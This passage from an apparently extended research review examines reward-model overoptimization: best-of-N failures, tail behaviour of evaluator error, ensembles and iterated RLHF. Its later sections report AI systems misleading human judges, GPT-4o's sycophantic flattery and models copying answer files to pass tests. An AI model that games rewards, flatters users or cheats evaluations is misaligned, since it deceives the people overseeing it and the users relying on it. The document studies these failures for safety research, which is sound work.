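The unfamiliar chat format was probably part of the cause of the decline. The original test left out the question and presented the answer as though it were the user's message. When Gui and colleagues kept the usual format and replaced the question with a note that it had been omitted, the clear decline disappeared. Anyone who tests a reward model in one format and uses it in another takes a similar risk.

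### Predicting where selection will fail

Gui and colleagues then asked whether a developer could have predicted the failures. They split each pair's prompts into two halves. If tail excess was negative on one half, they chose the best limit on N for that half and measured its gain on the other. Using each half in turn gave 130 cases. A limit clearly helped in nine, eight in programming and one in science questions.

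They scored each predictor by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen case where a limit helps as riskier than a randomly chosen case where the limit doesn't help. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Low tail excess | 0.983 |
| Low ranking accuracy | 0.972 |
| Wide spread among the top scores | 0.355 |

Tail excess and ranking accuracy were both very good predictors, and the small gap between them could be due to chance. In these data, the evaluators that ranked badly at the top were the same ones that ranked badly overall, although in theory an evaluator can rank well overall and still be unreliable at the top.

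The spread of the top scores predicted worse than guessing. Unlike the other two predictors, it uses no information about which answers are right. This is a reason not to judge an evaluator by its score tail alone, although the exact figures are uncertain because there were nine positive cases, nearly all from one task.

Limiting N raised accuracy by 9.2 points on average across the six failing pairs and by 0.85 points across all 65. For the evaluators that lowered accuracy from the start, the best limit was N = 1, which means not using the reward model. A softer rule, which chose answers at random but favored higher-ranked ones, raised accuracy by almost the same amount.

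### Ten thousand answers per problem

To test larger values of N, Yano and colleagues used a public collection with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems covered school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming. Six reward models from the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard scored the answers. For each N, the researchers drew N answers at random, kept the one with the highest score, and repeated this 1,000 times.

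The chance that a batch of N answers contained at least one right answer rose quickly with N. The chance of selecting a right answer often rose more slowly, and in some settings it levelled off or fell, so selecting right answers was a difficulty as well as generating them.

Right answers had higher average scores in every setting. Wrong answers often had more widely spread scores, though one of the six reward models, built on Qwen3 4B, was the main exception. Under the Gaussian model, this combination makes performance improve and then decline, and Yano and colleagues take it as a sign that such declines are common in practice.

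That inference assumes the extra spread reaches the top of the score range. But wrong answers include incoherent ones, which a good reward model may score extremely low. A long lower tail increases the variance without making wrong answers more likely to get the highest score.

Their own fits show that the Gaussian model is often too simple. They fitted several distributions to the scores of Pythia 12B's answers to competition mathematics problems, then tested whether each fit was acceptable. The table gives the range across four Skywork reward models for the scores of wrong answers.

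| Fitted distribution | Share of problems with an acceptable fit |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 9–45% |
| Student-t, which allows heavy tails | 9–48% |
| Skew-normal, which allows a lopsided shape | 41–67% |

Allowing heavy tails hardly improved the fit, while allowing a lopsided shape improved it greatly. This result, from newer reward models and realistic answers, agrees with the mostly light tails that Kwa and colleagues found. But the reported likelihoods suggest that each fit used only about 300 wrong answers, so the fits provide little evidence about scores rarer than one in a few hundred.

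#### Stopping early without labels

Yano and colleagues also tested a rule for stopping before a decline begins. After each new answer, the rule fits two overlapping Gaussian distributions to the scores so far. It treats the distribution with the higher average as the scores of right answers and the other as the scores of wrong answers. If the wrong answers' scores appear more spread out, the rule estimates the crossover size n* and stops once the batch reaches that size, but never before 32 answers.

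They report results for RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, the reward model with the most frequent declines. On datasets where accuracy declined at large N, the rule beat ordinary best-of-N and needed far fewer samples. It brought no improvement where accuracy kept rising. They also compared the rule with five variants of an earlier stopping rule at equal average compute. With a budget of 32 answers per problem, all six methods were between 31.6% and 31.8% accurate. With a budget of 1,024, the new rule reached 33.9%, while the best variant that could still use that budget reached 32.2%.

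The rule needs no labels because it treats the higher-scoring group as the right one. That assumption held on average throughout these data, but it would have failed for Starling on the Python tasks, where wrong programs usually scored higher than right ones. The rule would then have classified the wrong programs as right, with no way to detect the error from the scores.

### Weak reward models and a gold evaluator

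Declines are easier to produce with reward models much smaller than those above. Khalaf and colleagues trained reward models with 44 million parameters to imitate AlpacaRM, a larger reward model that served as the gold evaluator. They used 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons and, in some runs, deliberately mislabeled a quarter of them. Each small model then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts.

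In some runs, AlpacaRM's average score for the winner rose and then fell as N grew. When a small model disagreed with AlpacaRM throughout, the best policy was the unchanged base model. Because AlpacaRM is a learned model, the experiment measures how well the small models agree with it, and would not reveal mistakes they copied from it.

The researchers call their remedy hedging. One version is soft best-of-N, which chooses among N outputs at random with probabilities proportional to e^(λr), where r is the score and λ controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. When λ is zero, every output is equally likely. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, converts scores to ranks and finds the λ or N at which gold reward stops rising. In their tests, this avoided the decline in gold reward, but it needs gold scores for a calibration sample that includes enough top-ranked outputs.

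Best-of-N can do worse than soft selection even when only a small part of the ranking is wrong. In a controlled experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one summarization prompt and scored them with a reward model. They set true reward equal to that score everywhere except in the top ranks, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. When the fault covered only the top 5%, well-tuned soft selection earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-N from around N = 50, the size at which 92% of batches contain at least one answer from the faulty region. Because the researchers built the decline into the experiment, it illustrates the rank identity but doesn't show how often real reward models have such a fault.

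They also found a simple way to preview KL-penalised training. In Best-of-Poisson, the developer draws 1 + K outputs, where K is a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and keeps the best. Averaging over K gives the winner's rank u a density of

(1 + μu) · e^(μ(u−1)).

This is very close to the exponential weighting that KL-penalised training would produce if each output's score were its rank. When the two methods reach the same average score, their KL divergences differ by at most 0.007 nats. A developer can therefore see roughly what different penalty strengths would do without training a model for each. This works only for training on ranks, which are bounded, so it doesn't show what might happen with heavy-tailed raw scores.

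### Adjusting caution for each prompt

Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on school mathematics, competition mathematics, and multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry. They paired three base models of two to seven billion parameters with four reward models of 1.4 to eight billion, and drew 4,096 answers per prompt. As N rose to 1,024, accuracy under best-of-N typically rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. The pessimistic method avoided this decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails was more accurate than the pessimistic method and avoided most of the decline seen with best-of-N. A test with AlpacaRM as the gold evaluator gave a similar result.

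These declines look more common than those Gui and colleagues found, but Hsu and colleagues used much larger values of N and included older, smaller reward models.

The method uses a version of the Hill estimator to estimate a tail parameter κ for each prompt from its highest scores. Scores lie between 0 and 1. For each of the top √N scores, the method divides the next-highest score's distance from 1, taken from just below this top group, by the score's own distance from 1. It then averages the logarithms of these ratios. A large κ means that many answers score close to the maximum, which Hsu and colleagues call a heavy tail, though this is an unusual use of the term. The success of Best-of-Tails is therefore not evidence that reward models have heavy-tailed errors in the sense used in the theorems.

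κ also depends on the units of the score. Replacing every score r with 1 − (1 − r)² preserves the ranking but doubles κ. In their tests with checkable answers, Hsu and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing each prompt's estimate with the median across prompts. The rule is then most cautious on prompts where unusually many answers score near the maximum.

Such a rule could work well without detecting evaluator error, because skipping the highest-scoring answer may do little harm when many answers are nearly tied at the top. Part of the benefit may also come from moderation itself, since the main comparisons test Best-of-Tails against the two extremes and not against a fixed rule halfway between them.

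## Training experiments against a learned evaluator

Results for best-of-N may not carry over to reinforcement learning, which can reach outputs that no sample of realistic size from the base model would contain. Tracking true quality throughout training would take more human judgements than most researchers can afford. They usually use a large reward model, the gold evaluator, in place of people, and train a smaller reward model to imitate it.

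### The 2022 experiment

Later studies follow a design from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. They used a gold evaluator with 6 billion parameters to compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons each. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each reward model, using best-of-N in some runs and reinforcement learning in others, and recorded the gold evaluator's score throughout.

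With both methods the gold score rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and set the base model's gold score to zero. Two short formulas fit the curves:

- best-of-N: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how fast that gain shrinks. If quality and error were independent and Gaussian, the gold score would keep rising roughly in proportion to d, and β would be zero.

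With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-N formula gives a gold score that peaks at 1 when d = 2, at an N of about 150. The score falls to 0.66 at N = 60,000 and returns to the base model's level at around 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000, where its predictions held up well. That is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen, but it is only weak evidence for the prediction at 24 million.

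In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of α fitted reward models of every size, while β fell steadily as size increased. A larger reward model therefore mainly delayed the decline and made it gentler.

More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons greatly improved the gold score, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not improve it.

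Gao and colleagues tried a 6-billion-parameter language model alongside the 1.2-billion-parameter one. The larger model started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the two evaluators' scores was almost the same. The more capable model therefore did not appear to find the reward model's mistakes sooner, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

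A KL penalty brought no measurable benefit beyond that of stopping training early. Runs with a penalty reached the same gold score at a given KL divergence as runs without one, but their KL divergence stopped increasing sooner. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

All these curves measure agreement with the gold evaluator, which also makes mistakes. One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a small reward model picked the standard one, "A sponge", which the gold evaluator scored at 0.48. From 30,000 answers, it picked one about potholes, which the gold evaluator scored higher, at 0.55.

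### What more comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model and test it with newer systems. In their model, the qualities of all possible answers are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ, and a proportion p of those answers suits any given prompt. A developer has M comparisons and can move the policy at most K nats from the base model. The expected gain in quality is then at most

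σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K applies to any Gaussian variable under a KL budget. The limit from M comes from the number of answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The developer knows nothing about other answers, so no policy can beat picking the best of those 2pM. The highest of 2pM Gaussian draws lies at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with well-chosen comparisons, a policy can come within a constant factor of the bound.

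They conclude that the KL budget should grow like log(pM). Nobody can measure p, so this gives the budget's growth rate but not its size. Ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats.

The test used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached for any N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

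A linear function of log M explained 99.0% of the variation, and a statistical test found no significant difference between its fit and that of √(log M). For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) fit significantly better. Under either formula, additional data has diminishing returns. Doubling the largest dataset raises √(log M) by less than 3%.

Two features of the design limit the conclusion. First, the researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. Some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. Second, they did not run reinforcement learning but approximated it by reweighting the 8,192 sampled answers to each prompt, which cannot add answers that the base model failed to produce.

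The study supports the early part of the 2022 curves, where the gold score rises with the square root of the KL divergence, and adds the missing dependence on data. It does not explain the later decline, because the proxy in its proof is the posterior mean, the average quality of an answer given all the comparisons. With that proxy, a policy's expected quality equals its expected proxy score, so raising the proxy score cannot lower expected quality. Trained reward models evidently do not match the posterior mean.

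### Why quality falls when scores look light-tailed

Kwa and colleagues find the 2022 declines puzzling. If error is light-tailed and independent of quality, optimization should keep finding better outputs, and the open reward models they examined appeared to have light-tailed scores. They think the error is not independent of quality, because the outputs a reward model overrates most may have features that people dislike.

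Gao and colleagues give an example of how this could happen. Suppose longer answers are better throughout the reward model's training data. The model learns to reward length, and optimization then lengthens answers well past the point where length helps. This is extremal Goodhart, which they expect to account for most of β.

Kwa and colleagues offer two other possible explanations. A stronger search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed errors even though open ones do not.

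The proxy scores in OpenAI's 2022 runs are evidence against heavy tails. The average top score in best-of-N grows almost in proportion to d if scores are Gaussian, but like the cube root of N if they have a Pareto tail with P(X > x) = 1/x³. Between N = 1,000 and N = 60,000, the Gaussian score would rise by about a third and the Pareto score would roughly quadruple. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy score grew slightly more slowly than in proportion to d in best-of-N, and that it eventually grew roughly in proportion to d in reinforcement learning.

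A light-tailed score can have a heavy-tailed error, but this is easier to rule out in an experiment with a gold evaluator. The error is the proxy score minus the gold score, so it can exceed x only if the proxy score is above x/2 or the gold score is below −x/2. A heavy tail of overratings therefore requires a heavy upper tail in the proxy scores or a heavy lower tail in the gold scores. Aouad and colleagues plotted their gold evaluator's scores for 8,192 answers to each of four prompts. All four distributions were only mildly skewed towards low scores, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22.

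None of this rules out rare extremes beyond the range of the samples. Dependence is still the simpler explanation because it doesn't require unobserved extremes, and the failures on Python programs showed that dependence alone can make selection harmful.

### Heavy tails made by the experimenters

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of heavy tails by creating them artificially. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B on conversations, then trained it by reinforcement learning against a reward model with half a billion parameters. Before each update, they raised the absolute value of every score to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. A separate reward model with 1.7 billion parameters, Skywork-Reward-V2, served as the gold evaluator and had no influence on training.

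Raising scores to the power 1 leaves them unchanged, while raising them to the power 8 turns scores of 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 256 and 6,561. If the original scores are Gaussian, any power above 2 makes them heavy-tailed. The outputs keep the same order, so best-of-N would make the same choices, but training changes.

When the scores were heavy-tailed, the gold reward under a KL penalty rose and then collapsed, while the small reward model's score generally kept climbing. The researchers then tried Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, which more strongly penalize making a few outputs vastly more likely, and the gold reward typically rose and levelled off. They report the same contrast when they made the tails heavy by adding random noise to the scores, and when extreme scores came from outputs that exploited a reward model's weaknesses.

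The experiment shows that heavy-tailed rewards can cause a collapse under a KL penalty. It gives no evidence about how often ordinary reward models have such tails, and Zhang and colleagues say that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts.

Raising scores to a power also changes scores outside the tail. With the power 8, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004, so differences among ordinary outputs almost vanish and the extreme scores drive most of the training. The transformation preserves the original ranking, including any poor outputs near the top. The heavy tail therefore probably did harm by concentrating training on high-ranked outputs that the small reward model had already scored too high.

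Every run used the same penalty strength, β = 1, which makes the comparison between penalties slightly uneven. The Rényi divergence of an order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the runs that used it faced a stronger penalty as well as a differently shaped one. Some of their stability may come from the penalty's strength rather than its shape. Comparing the penalties at the best β for each would separate the two effects.

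The gold evaluator is again a language model, built on the same model family as the policy and the small reward model, so it may share their mistakes.

### Several reward models at once

If different reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should leave fewer mistakes to exploit. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much this can achieve. Suppose J judges each have error variance σ², with an average correlation of ρ between their errors. The variance of the averaged error is

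σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

As J grows, the first term approaches zero and the second approaches ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, adding judges can cut the variance by at most half.

Afrin and Shihab estimated that averaging a panel of four reward models was only as good as averaging about 1.5 independent judges. If the errors are Gaussian, the limit on how much best-of-N can overrate its winner is proportional to the standard deviation of the averaged error. Compared with a single judge, four independent judges would halve that limit, but 1.5 would lower it by only about 18%. The estimate may be too pessimistic because they measured errors against another learned judge, and they prove that random noise in that judge looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel.

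Developers sometimes treat disagreement among judges as a warning sign, but it cannot reveal a mistake that all the judges make. If an output's true value were two points lower and every judge overrated it by two points more, the scores would be the same, so no analysis of the scores alone could detect the difference.

The shape of the tail also affects how best to combine scores. Suppose five judges make independent errors with P(X > x) = 1/x³. A single judge overrates an output by more than 100 once in a million times. The average of the five does so about once in 24 million, and its tail still falls off as 1/x³, because one enormous error is enough to raise the average. The lowest of the five scores is that far off only when all five judges overrate the output by more than 100, which has a probability of 10⁻³⁰. The drawback of using the lowest score is that one harsh judge can give a good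 output a low score, and if the judges share a mistake, the lowest score is as wrong as the average.

Combining judges has brought modest gains in practice. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and held back 120 of the problems for the final test. Choosing by the average score of five judges gave a right answer on 10.0% of the test problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the average for single judges. Perfect selection would have reached 36.7%. Averaging helped more with estimating the chosen answer's quality than with choosing a better answer. It reduced the overrating of the chosen answer by 0.107 on a scale where a right answer is worth 1. None of the other ways they combined the judges, including taking the lowest score, clearly chose better answers than averaging. Their one training experiment, with three runs, was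 too small to be conclusive.

These results refine findings from 2023. Coste and colleagues proposed conservative ways of using an ensemble of evaluators, such as training against the lowest score, and found that these reduced overoptimization while simple averaging did little. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when their members already differed before learning from preferences than when they differed only in that last stage. They also found some failures that every member shared, which training could still exploit.

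### Retraining between rounds

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of retraining the reward model on new comparisons of the current model's outputs. Split a journey of length d into k rounds, each covering d/k with a fresh reward model. Each round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k such rounds add up to

d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that each round starts where the last one stopped.

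In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment for four rounds. The language model had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter gold evaluator supplied preferences for 1,000 prompts per round.

Retraining the reward model reduced overoptimization. With the first reward model, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL divergence and was much closer to the proxy score. Most methods improved little after the third round, as Gao and colleagues' formula predicts, and a small amount of overoptimization remained with every method the researchers tried.

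Training each new reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked best. Training on only the newest 1,000 worked less well, but still far better than the first round, which used the same amount of data. Comparisons of the current model's outputs are therefore more useful than the same number of comparisons of the original model's outputs, and a larger total helps further. The advantage of pooling may be unusually large here, because Gao and colleagues' reward models began to learn anything useful only somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 comparisons.

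The starting point mattered as much. The most reliable method started every round from the original language model and trained it against the improved reward model. Continuing from the latest model, as the formula assumes, worked worst. Once that model had overoptimized in the second round, better reward models did not fix it, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Prolonged training had also made its outputs less varied, so later rounds had less variety to learn from.

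Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from successive rounds. With the 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores was no better than using the newest model alone. With the 160-million-parameter models, both averaging and taking the lowest score improved much more, and by the fourth round their results came close to those from pooled data.

Average scores did not reveal all of the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because a few very high scores can strongly affect training while barely changing the mean. In every round, the two distributions became more similar as training proceeded, then diverged again at high KL divergence. They diverged fastest in the first round.

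## Records from human evaluators and working systems

A gold evaluator that is a language model can make the same mistakes as the reward model it checks. Some researchers have used people as evaluators instead, and a few companies and engineers have described what happened when they selected outputs by score in working products. The important details in each record are how large and common the evaluator's errors were, whether they fell mainly on poor outputs, and whether they were more common among the selected outputs.

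### People judging against the clock

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes wrong answers harder for people to spot. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

One model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average. For the reading task, the researchers trained against two reward models. The first learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the second from general preferences on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a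 pilot study had shown that people usually check programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

People then judged the outputs for 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each output came from before or after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

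| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so its rise does not come from the model failing on different questions. In the first row, the readers ended up choosing between two answers less accurately than chance.

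Most of the extra errors were approvals of wrong outputs. The error rate is the share of all outputs wrongly approved plus the share wrongly rejected, and the approval rate minus the correctness rate is the first share minus the second. If correctness stayed constant in the programming task, wrongful approvals rose by about 14 points and wrongful rejections hardly changed. In the first reading setting, wrongful approvals rose by about 11 points and wrongful rejections by about 5.

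The students checked the trained model's programs at least as carefully, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But those programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them hard to check by reading, and wrong ones often passed every test the students wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, yet only the untrained model's program failed the student's checks. In the reading task, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence.

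A verdict of right or wrong cannot be off by a huge amount, so this experiment contains no heavy-tailed error. Training made one kind of error more frequent, and that error could occur only on bad outputs.

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs in the original study's code had made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. They reran only one of the three settings, with the bugs corrected, and found no evidence to support the original claims. They describe their evidence as not comprehensive.

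The people in the original experiment did approve more of the trained models' wrong outputs, regardless of the state of the code, but the critique casts doubt on whether ordinary training produces such outputs. Another experiment, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), supports the original result. After training on feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses received the evaluator's top rating of 5, a 48% increase. On one benchmark, Marketplace, all four kinds of misleading language the researchers tracked also became more common, including unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements. With so many responses rated 5, the ratings could no longer separate honest responses from misleading ones.

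### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal.

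OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in more detail how this happened. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably strengthened the shift, since users sometimes prefer more agreeable answers.

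Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which generally looked good, and tested the model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy, and it released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let testers' doubts block a release even when the test results look good.

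The trial with users was not an independent check on the new reward, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. If users overrate agreeable answers, a model trained to please them will also do well in the trial. The testers who noticed a problem were applying a different standard.

OpenAI published no figures on how many responses were sycophantic or how far users overrated them. It also changed several things at once, so readers cannot tell from its account how much of the shift came from the ratings. The account is still good evidence that selecting for approval can move a widely used model in a direction its developer did not want.

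The account contains no evidence about the tail of the evaluators' error, and a heavy tail isn't needed to explain what happened. Suppose users approve of a flattering reply 72% of the time and of an equally informative frank reply 70% of the time. Even with this tiny bias, a model trained only on approval would learn to flatter in every conversation. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which also suggests a modest error that applied to many replies.

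### Automated loops that followed a wrong score

Developers increasingly let language models improve the instructions, or prompts, that other models follow. One model proposes a change to the prompt, a judge scores the results, and the loop keeps changes that score well. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops on contract review, legal compliance and code quality, and lists eleven ways the scores went wrong.

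The tax-rule case began with a wrong label. A program that converted reviewers' comments into labels marked a contract as compliant whenever it didn't find a particular piece of text, even if the reviewer had described a violation. It therefore labeled one contract "compliant" although the contract lacked mandatory tax clauses. The model under test correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge relied on the label and counted the report as a false alarm. The loop then deleted the tax-compliance rules from the prompt to make the model's output match the label.

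A single wrong label had led to a change in behaviour that could affect every later contract with the same defect. This can happen more easily when test sets are small. Most of Wahi's had fewer than 20 cases, and in a set of 17, matching one more label, even a wrong one, raises the pass rate by almost six points.

In another case, the loop was improving a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. One proposed change replaced the scoring guide in the judge's prompt with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, and the program that read its output silently filled in a 3 for everything. The average distance from the reference scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop promoted the changed prompt.

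A constant score can win this way because average distance does not measure whether the judge can tell good code from bad. Suppose four packages deserve 2, 3, 3 and 4. A judge that gives 3, 4, 4 and 5 ranks them perfectly, but its average distance from the right scores is 1. A judge that gives every package a 3 has an average distance of only 0.5 but does not rank them. The first judge would be much more useful for best-of-N selection.

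Wahi is inconsistent about how this failure was found. The main text credits only a human audit, but a table lists the failure among the changes that automatic checks rejected or reversed.

The judge itself made other errors, and these did coincide with low quality. It scored a service 4 out of 5 for robustness, although the service never released the memory it used and would crash under sustained load. A human expert gave it 1. The judge also praised some code as "defensive" even though it discarded every error without reporting it. In both cases, tidy, conventional code hid a serious defect, much like the polished but wrong programs that reward models overrated in best-of-N tests.

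The assumption that error is independent of quality cannot hold exactly for a judge scoring on a bounded scale, unless the judge never overrates anything. A package that deserves 1 out of 5 can be overrated by as much as four points, but one that deserves 5 cannot be overrated.

In two further cases, optimization found errors that nobody had pointed out. In the first, the loop detected that a judge favoured certain legal terms and added a standard opening full of them to every explanation. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model became no better at finding defects. In the second, models under test found files containing the expected answers and copied them. They passed all 47 cases in a contract test, but only 32 when Wahi removed their access to files. The cheating came to light because the models passed a case with a nonsensical expected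 answer, which treated a full stop as a fatal violation and could only be matched by cheating. Wahi now plants such cases.

These failures were intermittent. Over about 50 rounds of optimization, the automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. A reviewing language model had approved six of these, but they lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. In a run on the largest test set, which had 100 cases, the checks rejected or reversed no changes.

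The paper's evidence on repairing a judge is limited. Four rounds of rewriting the scoring guide brought no improvement. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised the number of code packages on which it exactly matched the reference scores from 23 to 28 of 54, but it had already matched 25 with the original guide. Human experts had scored only 15 of the 54 packages, and a language model calibrated to those experts had scored the rest. All the models came from one family, and outsiders cannot check the results because Wahi's systems are private.

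### Online product tests

In online product tests, extreme scores are not usually mistakes. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product and compares the results. The true effect of the change is its quality, and the measured effect is its score.

In *A/B Testing* (2018), an early version of *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), Azevedo, Deng and colleagues studied 1,466 tests of changes to Microsoft's search engine Bing. The tests averaged about 20 million users each. Most changes hardly affected the main measure, the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for. The measured effects had a standard deviation of 0.063%, but the largest was a gain of 1.525%.

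Each measured effect is a difference between averages over millions of users, so the error due to chance is very nearly Gaussian. Its standard deviation, known as the standard error, was 0.029% in an average test and never more than 0.099%. The largest gain was more than 15 times the largest standard error. A Gaussian error exceeds five standard errors upward only about once in 3.5 million tests, so chance cannot explain a gain this large.

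The true effects, by contrast, had a very heavy tail. Azevedo and colleagues fitted a Student t distribution to them and estimated a tail exponent of 1.15, so an effect twice as large is only about 2.2 times as rare. This is the reverse of catastrophic Goodhart, because a very high score comes almost entirely from quality.

The best way to correct a measured effect therefore depends on its size. In *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) give a heavy-tailed prior close to their estimates for Bing and a Gaussian prior matched to the mean and variance of the same data. The table applies both priors to a test with a standard error of 0.0224%.

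| Measured gain | Size in standard errors | Expected true gain, heavy-tailed prior | Expected true gain, Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045% | 2.0 | about 0.006% | about 0.017% |
| 0.15% | 6.7 | about 0.14% | about 0.06% |

The smaller gain would pass the usual test of statistical significance but is mostly luck, while almost all of the larger gain is real. With a Gaussian prior, the company would overestimate the effect of the first change and greatly underestimate that of the second.

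Selection is valuable here because the average change made search slightly worse, by an estimated 0.0011%. Because most of the benefit comes from a few large successes that even a small test can detect, Azevedo and colleagues recommend testing more ideas with fewer users each. They estimate that a test with 1 million users captures 75% of the value of one with 20 million.

The researchers first removed any test that showed signs of a technical fault, and the error in the remaining tests is close to Gaussian only if this screening worked. In a faulty test, one version may load more slowly because of how the company set up the comparison, or the split between the two groups may not be random. Such faults can produce errors far larger than the standard error, and the researchers point out that a few of them could make true effects look heavy-tailed when they are not.

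Where tests are small or unscreened, practitioners expect the opposite of what happened at Bing. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022; Deng also worked on the Bing study) cites Twyman's law, which holds that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. Its example is a published test that reported a 337% increase in the share of visitors who responded to a web page, after 3 of 82 visitors responded to the old page and 12 of 75 responded to the new one.

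A test that small has only about a 3% chance of detecting an improvement of realistic size. If a third of such ideas truly work, and a useless idea has a 2.5% chance of producing a significant improvement by luck, the probability that a significant result is false is

(0.025 × 2/3) / (0.025 × 2/3 + 0.03 × 1/3) ≈ 63%.

A marketing study based on 919 visits found that rounding the corners of buttons and other page elements raised clicks by 55%. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues later repeated the comparison on three websites with about 2 to 3 million users each. In *Power Analysis is Essential* (2026), they reported increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant.

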